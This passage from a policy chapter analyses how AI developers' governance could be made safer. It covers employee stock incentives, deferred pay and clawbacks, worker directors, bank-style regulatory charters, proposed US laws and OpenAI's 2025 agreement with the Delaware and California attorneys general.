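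Employees and executives who sell shares before a flotation have less money at stake in the share price. According to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, OpenAI's staff had sold more than $9 billion of shares in at least eight sales over five years. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had bought back about $7 billion more.

Anthropic's employees mostly kept their shares in a sale that valued the company at $350 billion, selling less than investors wanted to buy, according to *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026). This was probably in part because they expected a better price after the company went public, and the November offering valued it at $1.5 trillion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026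 earnings, so the share price in those months matters a great deal to them. OpenAI's employees are still waiting for a listing, and *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman has said the company won't rush.

The chapter uses this motive to help explain why OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman returned, a sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter calls its account speculative. Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, but they could also have wanted him back because they trusted him and the board had told them so little.

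### Pay that arrives years later

The simplest remedy is to delay people's pay and cancel it if something goes wrong. The 2008 financial crisis shows why the delay matters. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales in the years before the bank collapsed, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion.

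Suppose an AI executive would gain $3 million by releasing a model before testing is finished. There is a 5% chance that a serious failure comes to light within three years and a 15% chance within seven. If the executive would forfeit deferred pay worth $30 million today after such a failure, the expected loss is $1.5 million with a three-year deferral and $4.5 million with a seven-year deferral, so only the longer deferral outweighs the gain from releasing early.

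But delaying pay is expensive for the company. An executive who discounts future money at 10% a year would need a promise of about $40 million in three years, or $58 million in seven, to match $30 million now. The Harvard chapter considers delays much longer than three years infeasible because recruits would go elsewhere. Recent practice supports this. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI cut new employees' wait for their first shares from twelve months to six and then ended it, and that xAI reportedly made a similar change.

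British banks imposed long waits for bonuses because regulators required all of them to. From 2016, the most senior bankers had to wait up to seven years for at least 40% of their bonuses (60% for large bonuses), with none of the deferred part paid in the first three years. Banks also had to be able to take bonuses back for seven years after awarding them. Kleymenova and Tuna's *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021) found that after Britain introduced earlier, milder pay rules, its banks posed less risk to the financial system, but more of their chief executives left by choice. Regulators shortened the wait for senior bankers to four years in 2025, partly to help London compete for staff.

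Deferring managers' pay for longer does not always make a bank safer, because its owners can change the rest of the contract. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp show mathematically that moderate deferral can make managers more careful, especially if they have good outside offers. Very strict rules backfire, because owners may settle for less care if deferral makes it expensive to reward. AI researchers have excellent outside offers, so moderate deferral should work better on them than on most people, provided their next employer has to defer pay too.

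At most companies, the board also has to decide whether a failure has happened, and it may have approved the release itself. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay, but only after a public scandal over some two million accounts that staff had opened without customers' clear permission. American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover some executive bonuses after an accounting error, even if those executives weren't at fault. Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq brings it under that rule, but releasing a dangerous model wouldn't trigger it because the rule covers only misstated accounts.

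Forfeiture, like an accident condition on funding, gives people an incentive to hide problems, and the incentive grows with the number of people who stand to lose. If Anthropic deferred half of its employees' stock and cancelled it after an investigator reported any serious safety failure, 5,300 people would lose an average of $22 million each. It would be wiser to penalize only the executives who skipped a required test or concealed a result, and to exempt anyone who raised the problem. An outsider should decide who forfeits stock, because a company can also use forfeiture to silence critics. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and dropped the terms.

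### Bonuses for safety

A company can also pay extra for good safety results. The Harvard chapter suggests performance share units, which are awards that convert into shares after about three years. Staff would get more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. The chapter proposes that an external referee, modeled on Anthropic's trust, measure the results, because a board that is drifting from its mission could adjust the figures.

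Even an honest evaluator can use the wrong measure of safety. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety and paid its executives about two-thirds of their possible safety bonus. Its formula counted the rate and potential severity of incidents, both of which had improved. After an outcry, the executives donated the money. A formula based on frequent small accidents can miss the conditions for a rare large one, and an AI company that based bonuses on counts of harmful chatbot answers could make the same mistake.

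Staff can also classify a serious incident as minor or train a model specifically to pass the test. Rewarding people for finding dangers works better in one respect, because they gain by reporting them. But someone has to reject trivial findings, and the reward doesn't make managers act on serious ones.

Safety bonuses are also small compared with employees' stock. A $200,000 bonus, generous in most industries, would be worth less to an Anthropic employee with average holdings than a half-percent rise in the share price. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. To affect decisions at either company, safety would have to determine a large part of the stock award.

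### Paying executives like lenders

Companies could instead promise executives part of their pay as a fixed sum due years later. Economists call this inside debt, and company pensions are often a form of it. Executives gain nothing extra from that sum when profits rise, but they may lose all of it if the company goes bankrupt.

Suppose an executive owns 1% of a company worth $1 billion. A risky product has a 90% chance of raising the company's value to $1.2 billion and a 10% chance of destroying it. Launching raises the expected value of the executive's shares from $10 million to $10.8 million, so the executive launches. If the company also owes the executive $10 million, launching adds a 10% chance of losing that money. That is an expected loss of $1 million, which outweighs the $0.8 million gain. Any debt above $8 million would be enough to make the executive decide against launching.

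This doesn't require anyone to measure safety, because bankruptcy sets the penalty. Investors seem to expect it to reduce risk. Wei and Yermack, in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011), found that when American companies first disclosed that they owed their chief executives large debts of this kind, the companies' bonds rose in price and their shares fell. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to shares in 2006 were less likely to default during the crisis. The pay may not have caused this, since banks that were already cautious may have been more likely to choose it.

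A disaster for the public may not bankrupt an AI company. Anthropic has well over $100 billion in cash, so its executives would expect to collect almost any debt it owed them. The contract could cancel the debt after a safety failure, but that again raises the problem of defining one. Credit Suisse paid some staff partly in awards that would lose their value in a crisis. The bank still took ruinous risks, and when the awards were cancelled along with its CoCos in 2023, staff went to court over them.

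Debt could also help a startup avoid creating superstakeholders. The Harvard chapter describes two proposals. A "corporate social responsibility bond" need not be repaid if the company meets its social goals. "FLY paper" is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both would raise cash for salaries and make abandoning the mission costly for shareholders. But buyers would have to accept a poor return for the public's sake, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few such buyers to fund an AI company.

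### What worker directors have done

Unlike pay, which changes what employees want, votes give them power to act on what they already want. Germany has the longest experience of worker directors at large companies. At companies there with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. At those with more than 2,000, workers elect half, but shareholders can still outvote them because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

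Worker directors don't appear to do companies serious harm. In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring them at newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change and found no effect on wages, no clear effect on profits and, if anything, more investment. Giving workers half the seats may lower a company's value more than giving them a third. Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31% discount to those where workers had a third of the seats, although companies big enough to need equal representation also differ in other ways.

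There is some evidence that worker directors make companies more cautious. In *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (2018), Lin, Schmid and Xuan found that banks lend on better terms to German companies with more worker directors, apparently because employees, like lenders, prefer a steady business. But these employees live mainly on their salaries, so the result may not apply to people with $44 million in stock. Employee ownership of roughly 30% did not make Lehman Brothers careful.

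Employees can also be cautious about a company's finances without being concerned for the public. Workers held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Managers can also buy the cooperation of employee representatives. In 2008 a German court convicted the former head of Volkswagen's works council, a body that represents employees, over a scheme in which he received nearly €2 million in secret bonuses.

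### Ferreras's second chamber

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants to go further than Germany. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that AI is hard to regulate from outside. Developers learn what their systems can do long before officials do, so governments either write clumsy rules or depend on the companies for advice. AI also keeps changing, and developers make ethical choices throughout its development, so a rulebook like the one for car safety won't work. The workers, whom Ferreras calls "labor investors", are the people who know enough to make those choices well.

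Each company would therefore have two chambers, one elected by shareholders and one by workers. Together they would choose the top managers, and major strategic decisions would need a majority in both. The workers' chamber could not lose on a tie-break, as German worker directors can.

Ferreras's case for a workers' chamber is strongest on knowledge. Its members would know much more about the company than trustees or government directors do, and they could tell a real safety test from a token one. Employees have also used their power for ethical ends. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Around a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. But Maven was a tiny part of Google's business, so opposing it cost the signatories almost nothing as shareholders.

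The proposal also assumes that workers and capital investors want different things, which may not be true at a leading AI company. A workers' chamber at OpenAI in November 2023 would presumably have blocked Altman's dismissal.

Whether shared interests make a staff vote harmful depends on what the vote can do. If it can only delay a release, staff who care solely about the share price will never use it, and the public is no worse off. If it can also remove a chief executive's critics or overrule a steward, the same staff can do damage. Anthropic's employees have some of this kind of power, since their Class E votes, combined with the founders', can override the trust. A vote designed for safety would let employees block company actions but give them no say over the trust.

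### Making a vote usable

In a vote of all staff, other employees could easily outvote those who know most about the risks. If 100 of 5,300 employees test models for dangerous abilities, a unanimous objection from them to a release would account for less than 2% of eligible votes. A company could instead let a fifth of its testing staff trigger a 30-day delay and a report to the steward. Managers might respond by moving critics to other teams or filling the testing team with allies, so the company should fix the list of voters before testing begins and keep the ballot secret.

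Employees who vote on risks also need to be free to discuss them. Ferreras quotes a 2024 open letter in which AI workers complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Ferreras thinks whistleblower protection is not enough by itself, because companies can offset it with generous departure packages that require silence. Such protection still matters for a staff veto, because employees who fear being fired for telling colleagues about a failed test can't organize a vote on it. California passed a law in 2025 that bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers able to act. A company's charter could extend the same protection to discussions among voters.

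Employees can object and leave more easily if they already own their shares, which complicates the case for deferring awards. An employee with seven years of unpaid awards has a great deal to lose by angering a manager. Deferral therefore suits executives, who make the final decisions, better than the researchers whose objections the company needs to hear.

An ordinary startup could easily adopt a delay vote but would gain little from it, because a dozen employees who work beside the founder every day can hardly vote in secret. At a larger company, the outcome would depend on how cautious the employees were. The Harvard chapter warns that employees who doubt the dangers of AI may move to companies that pay more and impose fewer conditions. The remaining staff would be more willing to use their veto, but those who left could build the same model for a rival.

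## What would a regulatory charter require of an AI company?

A careful AI company would have less to fear from its rivals if the law held them to the same standards. One way to do that is a regulatory charter, a permission to operate that prescribes how a company is governed and that the government can withdraw. Banks already work under such charters.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) has a very different kind of charter, which its founders write, the state files without judging, and stockholders can later amend. A state can dissolve a corporation that breaks the law, but Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes this as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Delaware used it in 2018 against Backpage, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. The New Republic suggests that states avoid dissolving corporations because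 they worry about losing corporate tax revenue.

A regulatory charter gives a company permission to operate and prescribes who makes its decisions and who can remove those people. It can also include rules of conduct, such as a duty to report accidents, but such rules alone don't require a company to get permission to operate. A product licence is narrower than a charter. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, it decides whether the maker can sell that drug, but not who sits on the maker's board.

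### What a bank's regulator can do

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, charters national banks. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a new bank needs at least five organizers, at least five directors and a sound business plan. The OCC checks that the managers are competent and that the organizers are honest. For at least two years after the bank opens, the OCC can block the hiring of any officer or the election of any director.

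An AI regulator could vet a developer's chief executive, head of safety and directors in the same way. It might have asked Anthropic why none of its trustees was known mainly for work on AI safety. But the OCC expects directors to buy enough stock to show a financial commitment to the bank's success, whereas an alignment steward is supposed to have no financial stake. Bank regulators have also seen thousands of banks fail and know what bad management looks like, while an AI regulator would have very little experience to go on.

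Anyone who wants control of an American bank must also notify its regulator first, and the regulator can object. Acquiring 10% of the votes is often enough to require notice. A similar rule for AI would have to cover deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff without buying the company. A regulator could police such a deal better than the holder of a golden share could, because the regulator would also supervise the company doing the hiring.

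A charter can limit what a bank does. The OCC can charter a bank for a special purpose, such as running trusts, and the bank needs approval to change that purpose. An AI charter could allow a company to train models up to a certain size, or to sell models but not use them to automate AI research. Regulators know in advance what running a trust involves, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so an AI regulator would have to repeat its review after every large training run.

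Inspection is the easiest power to transfer from bank regulation to AI. Examiners visit most American banks every 12 to 18 months and work permanently inside the largest ones. Evaluators could work inside an AI company, see test results as they arrive and talk to the staff who ran the tests. But they would lack bank examiners' agreed method of measurement. Accounting rules set out how to value a loan, but no comparable standard exists for measuring how dangerous a model is.

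The main warning sign for bank regulators is a fall in capital, which is roughly the value of a bank's assets minus its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. When it runs low, the U.S. Code requires regulators to act in steps, and a legislature could adapt this approach for AI.

| Bank's capital | What happens to the bank | Possible version for an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
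| Below the minimum | It must file a repair plan, generally within 45 days, and cannot enter a new line of business without approval | After failing a security inspection, it files a repair plan and starts no larger training run |
| Far below the minimum | The regulator must take at least one further step, such as ending a risky activity or dismissing directors | After it conceals an incident, the regulator suspends a model or removes the executives responsible |
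| Critically low | The regulator normally closes it or takes it over within 90 days | After it loses control of a model, the regulator takes charge of its computers and model weights |

Credit unions face the same 90-day limit under a parallel section of the U.S. Code. Congress introduced these steps for banks in 1991, after regulators let insolvent savings institutions stay open through the 1980s, hoping they would recover. It is harder to dissuade a regulator from acting when the law requires it to act, much as a foundation benefits from a veto that nobody can waive. Any company that controls a weak bank must also guarantee the bank's repair plan, for up to 5% of the bank's assets. A similar rule would make a technology company that controlled an AI developer pay for the developer's safety repairs.

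The comparison with banks is weakest here. Accountants can calculate a bank's capital every quarter, but no single number measures an AI developer's safety. A bank tends to weaken over months, while a thief could copy a model in hours. And whoever buys a failed bank keeps its loans, whereas much of an AI developer's value would leave with its staff. Seizure could help a regulator shut down or guard a dangerous model, but it probably wouldn't keep the business going.

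### What the law already requires

No AI developer needed a charter like this in late 2026. The American law that most directly affects developers' governance is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

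California lets AI companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York put its AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks, but the office cannot choose or remove a developer's directors.

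The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The reporting duty has been hard to apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, possibly because the scope of the duty is unclear. A voluntary EU code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, asks developers to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including the board.

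None of these laws determines who elects a developer's directors or who can overrule its chief executive. The closest thing to a charter is a set of conditions that two state attorneys general agreed on with OpenAI and no other developer.

### Proposals to change who decides

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018 and again in December 2024, would put large companies in every industry under a federal charter. According to her office's *Warren Renews Fight for Economic Growth That Benefits Workers* (2024), it would apply to corporations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their directors would have to consider employees, customers and others as well as shareholders, and employees would choose at least 40% of the board. Directors and officers could not sell shares within five years of receiving them.

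The duty to consider other people would add little, because it would be about as weak as it is in a PBC. Davis Polk's *Senator Warren’s Accountable Capitalism Act Modeled on the Public Benefit Corporation*, a law firm's note on the bill, points out that a company would not be liable for failing to create a public benefit. The board seats would matter more. At Anthropic, employees would elect 40% of the seven directors, which rounds up to three. If the trust kept its four seats, there would be none left for the founders' special share or the public's shares to elect. Whether that made Anthropic more cautious would depend on employees who hold an average of $44 million in its stock. The five-year ban on selling shares might do more for safety, because it would impose on every large company a delay that one company can hardly impose alone without losing recruits.

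In June 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a much bigger change. His campaign's AI plan, *First, Do No Harm*, would require all leading AI developers to be PBCs and would have the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of their directors. These directors could not work for a major technology company afterwards. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up controlling interests in AI developers. The plan also includes rules of conduct, such as testing by a new federal agency before release.

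A public majority on the board could forbid a release, whereas the Sanders bill would give the government half the seats, which might only produce a tie. A public majority would also displace Anthropic's trust, since two bodies cannot each choose most of the same board. The divestment rule would affect companies very unevenly. Google would have to separate from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but could probably keep its non-voting stake in Anthropic because that stake isn't a controlling interest. The plan leaves open the hardest question, which is how the public majority would be chosen. "Publicly appointed" could mean anything from a president's choice to a panel drawn by lot.

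McDonnell and Rozenshtein would start with rewards for companies that adopt a preferred structure. A regulator could give those companies more freedom to design their own safety tests, or inspect the tests less often. Governments could favour them when awarding contracts, and could set up an independent body that owns useful patents and trade secrets and shares them only with well-governed companies. At the extreme, a federal regulator would charter every AI developer, impose governance requirements and revoke the charter of a company that behaved unsafely. McDonnell and Rozenshtein don't want the government to appoint a majority of the directors.

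Contracts and patents seem safer rewards than lighter testing, because a regulator that tested well-governed companies less would be relying on governance structures before verifying that they work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves say that the evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures is inconclusive, and warn that such structures could lull regulators into a false sense of security. The best evidence for mandating a structure comes from companies owned by foundations, mostly in Europe. Studies generally find that these companies perform about as well financially as ordinary ones and often take somewhat less risk, but few studies have examined their effects on society.

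Fan and Nguyen propose a smaller structural change, amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. American listed companies already need an audit committee of independent directors, so investors would understand the idea. A safety committee can ensure that somebody on the board asks about safety, but the rest of the board can still outvote it.

### Proposals to change what companies do

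Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to regulate what developers do and leave their ownership alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on leading developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives their terms:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
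- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
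- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These are rules of conduct, although the power to block a training run comes close to licensing. They would not change Anthropic's trust or its five classes of stock. They would also work at a company with no steward, which is an advantage over any plan that depends on finding good directors.

OpenAI's own federal plan is weaker on the same point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the plan would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before each release, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Banking law has a similar default for some decisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank's application to reorganize under a holding company took effect after 30 days unless the OCC responded.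 But a new bank cannot open until the OCC gives final approval, and an AI release that nobody can undo is more like opening a bank than reorganizing one.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, one of the academics Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, whom Stanton also interviewed, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety.

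### Why one careful company is not enough

The main argument for a common rule is that a company that delays a release for safety on its own loses business to its rivals. Suppose two developers each earn 50 if they release new models now. Waiting three months to run better safety tests costs a company 5. If only one waits, it also loses business worth 20 to the other.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
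| --- | --- | --- |
| Company releases now | Earns 50 | Earns 70 |
| Company waits | Earns 25 | Earns 45 |

A company that chooses to wait loses 25, whatever its rival does. If a law makes both of them wait, each earns 45 instead of 50, a loss of only 5. A board that would give up 10 for public safety will therefore refuse to wait alone but support a law that makes everyone wait, and the two positions are consistent.

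Anthropic's recent conduct roughly fits this pattern. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using new models for AI research. Amodei wants a law to require a much longer wait, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't think it can wait that long on its own.

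A common rule would also help a steward resist investors. If the law required a safety feature everywhere, a technology company could no longer escape a golden share's veto by hiring the startup's team and building the product without the feature.

The case for a common rule is strongest for misuse. A terrorist will use whichever model helps most, so one company achieves almost nothing by waiting while a rival's model is available. Waiting alone achieves more if the worry is that each developer might lose control of its own model, because one company's caution then removes its own part of the risk.

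Amodei also gives a reason to think a company can lose little by acting alone. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If a reputation for safety brought in staff and customers worth 25, the company would lose nothing by waiting. This may well work for cheap, visible practices, but Amodei doesn't consider self-regulation enough, because one company that defects can endanger the public.

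Safeguards can lose a company business to a rival, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump turned against the company. OpenAI took the Pentagon contract the same day, as the opinion newsletter *Sam Altman's Endgame* recounts, although OpenAI said its agreement had similar limits. The customer objecting to the safeguards was the government, so if Anthropic had needed a federal charter, officials could have threatened its right to operate as well as its contracts. A charter law would therefore need narrow grounds for revocation and a quick appeal to a court.

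### Rivals abroad

A national government can require a charter from anyone who sells AI in its territory, which would protect careful companies' business at home. But foreign companies could still release models sooner and win customers elsewhere, and foreign armies could still use those models. A developer might also move abroad, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out, though one with billions of dollars in American data centres could not do so quickly.

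The damage depends on how far ahead the regulated companies are. An industry with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a three-month wait, but repeating the wait for every model could use up the lead. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of advanced chips to China and Chinese access to data centres abroad, and by guarding model weights against theft. The other approach is to bind rivals too. El-Sayed proposes a treaty with authority to pause dangerous development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States and China develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. A charter would help with verification, because a government that already has inspectors inside its own companies has evidence to show the other side.

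### Who controls the regulator?

A regulator may come to serve the companies it supervises. American banks have been able to choose their regulator by choosing a type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of the total. For years the agency found serious problems in Washington Mutual's mortgage lending but did little to stop them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

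The same arrangement would be worse in AI, where the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers. A regulator funded by equal fees would get about a fifth of its budget from each. Congress could fund the regulator from taxes instead. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is less than the combined value of the company stock held by two Anthropic employees with average holdings.

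Private evaluators have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each developer engage at least one independent evaluator to review its risk reports. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and those agencies gave many bad bonds high ratings. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself, but it would still have to hire from a very small pool of experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California agency that receives reports of AI incidents.

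### Rules that arrive late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes governments as slow to respond to AI. Ziosi describes the difficulty of timing regulation as an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof.

Bank law partly avoids going out of date by leaving the details to regulators. Congress wrote the steps for dealing with a weak bank into law but told the agencies to set the capital levels. It also let them drop some measures that no longer worked. The OCC can attach conditions to a single bank's approval without writing a new rule for all banks. An AI regulator with these powers could change a required test within weeks. Structural requirements also go out of date more slowly than tests do. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may be useless in a year, but a rule letting evaluators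 speak to the board without the chief executive's permission would still make sense.

A regulator that can easily change one company's conditions can also use them to punish it. Written reasons, deadlines and appeals would reduce that danger but slow the regulator down.

### Newcomers and small companies

Charters can also protect the companies that already have them. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Banking lends that suspicion some support. Anyone founding a federal savings association must show that the community needs it and that it will not cause "undue injury" to existing lenders. Bank Director's *applicants race to secure national bank charters* describes executives from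 outside banking who are surprised by how arduous the process is.

A charter law doesn't have to protect incumbents. In 2008 the OCC's explicit policy was not to shield existing banks from healthy competition. The number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year to fewer than one after the financial crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), by the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimates that at least three-quarters of the decline, which many people blamed on regulation, would have happened anyway because of low interest rates and a weak economy. An AI law could forbid the regulator to consider harm to competitors and set a deadline for its decisions on new applications.

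Weiss rejects Aligned Structuring as a benchmark for public policy, partly because of what it would cost the median startup. But some of that cost comes from having an unusual charter, and would disappear if every startup had the same one. The rest would remain, because investors would still have less control over their money and could put it into other industries.

Informal control differs from company to company, as Weiss points out, and a uniform rule such as "every developer must have a trust" would not account for this. A regulator that examined each application, as the OCC does, could ask who supplies the company's computing power and whether the staff would leave if the founders did. It could then require different safeguards at different companies.

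Size thresholds would exempt most startups. The threshold is $500 million in revenue in SB 53 and $1 billion in the Warren bill. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from compliance costs. One possible reason is that large customers ask small suppliers for the same paperwork. Revenue can also be a poor guide to danger. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had not sold a product.

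A threshold based on computing power would cover a company like that once it trained a large enough model, but not a startup with a dozen employees and a small model that could help design viruses. For the startup, a licence covering the one dangerous product would make more sense than a charter for the whole business.

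## What did two attorneys general obtain from OpenAI?

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. In return, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, several of them about safety. This is the closest public officials have come to writing safety terms into an AI company's governing documents. The attorneys general used charity law because neither state licenses AI developers.

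### Why the states had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give its property away, so states let an official sue instead. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

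The nonprofit's most valuable assets were its control of the business and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. If its directors had given these up for too little, either attorney general could have sued. Part of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI restructuring by about the end of 2025, so a lawsuit might have cost OpenAI that money by delaying the restructuring, even if OpenAI eventually won.

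A startup founded as a business has no charitable property for a state to protect, which is why xAI could drop its public benefit corporation status almost unnoticed.

### The first plan and its critics

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion.

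In April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees wrote to both attorneys general. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), distinguished OpenAI's legal purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, from its attempt to build AGI. A different coalition petitioned California the same month. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused that coalition of "serious misconceptions".

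On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. A second letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why that control might achieve little. Suppose the directors of an ordinary PBC release a model too early for the sake of profit, and the nonprofit fires them. Their replacements have the same duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, and may feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general would face the same limit, because they supervise only the nonprofit's directors and cannot exceed those directors' powers.

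The letter therefore asked for a charter that put the mission above every other interest, along with a way to enforce it. The attorneys general got roughly that, but only for decisions about safety and security.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced closely matching terms the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The wording below comes from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

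| Subject | Key wording | How long it lasts | What backs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation has "sole power and authority" to appoint them | While the foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N | The company's charter, which the company can't change to the foundation's disadvantage without its consent |
| What directors may weigh on safety and security | They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission | Until the foundation agrees to amend the charter | The same charter, and the attorneys general |
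| The foundation's safety committee | It can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models" | No end date, but the foundation need only warn California before changing the committee's authority | A contract between the foundation and the company |
| Warning of major changes | "at least 21 days' prior written notice" to California | Until OpenAI and California both agree to end the agreement | The Superior Court in San Francisco |

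The foundation's Class N stock works like a golden share and is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting stock of the same name. It lets the foundation appoint directors and block a sale of the company, a change to its mission, or most new stock with votes for directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire financial stake.

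The foundation has less control over removing directors than over appointing them. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its 26% of the shares against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the foundation sold its shares to pay for grants, the other shareholders would need only a two-thirds majority among themselves, though the foundation would still choose the replacement.

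The rule on what OpenAI's directors may consider prevents them from citing a duty to stockholders as a reason to break a safety promise. But they can argue that an early release serves the mission, for example because revenue pays for research or because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. The rule applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that phrase. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls it unfortunate that the rule doesn't clearly cover other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

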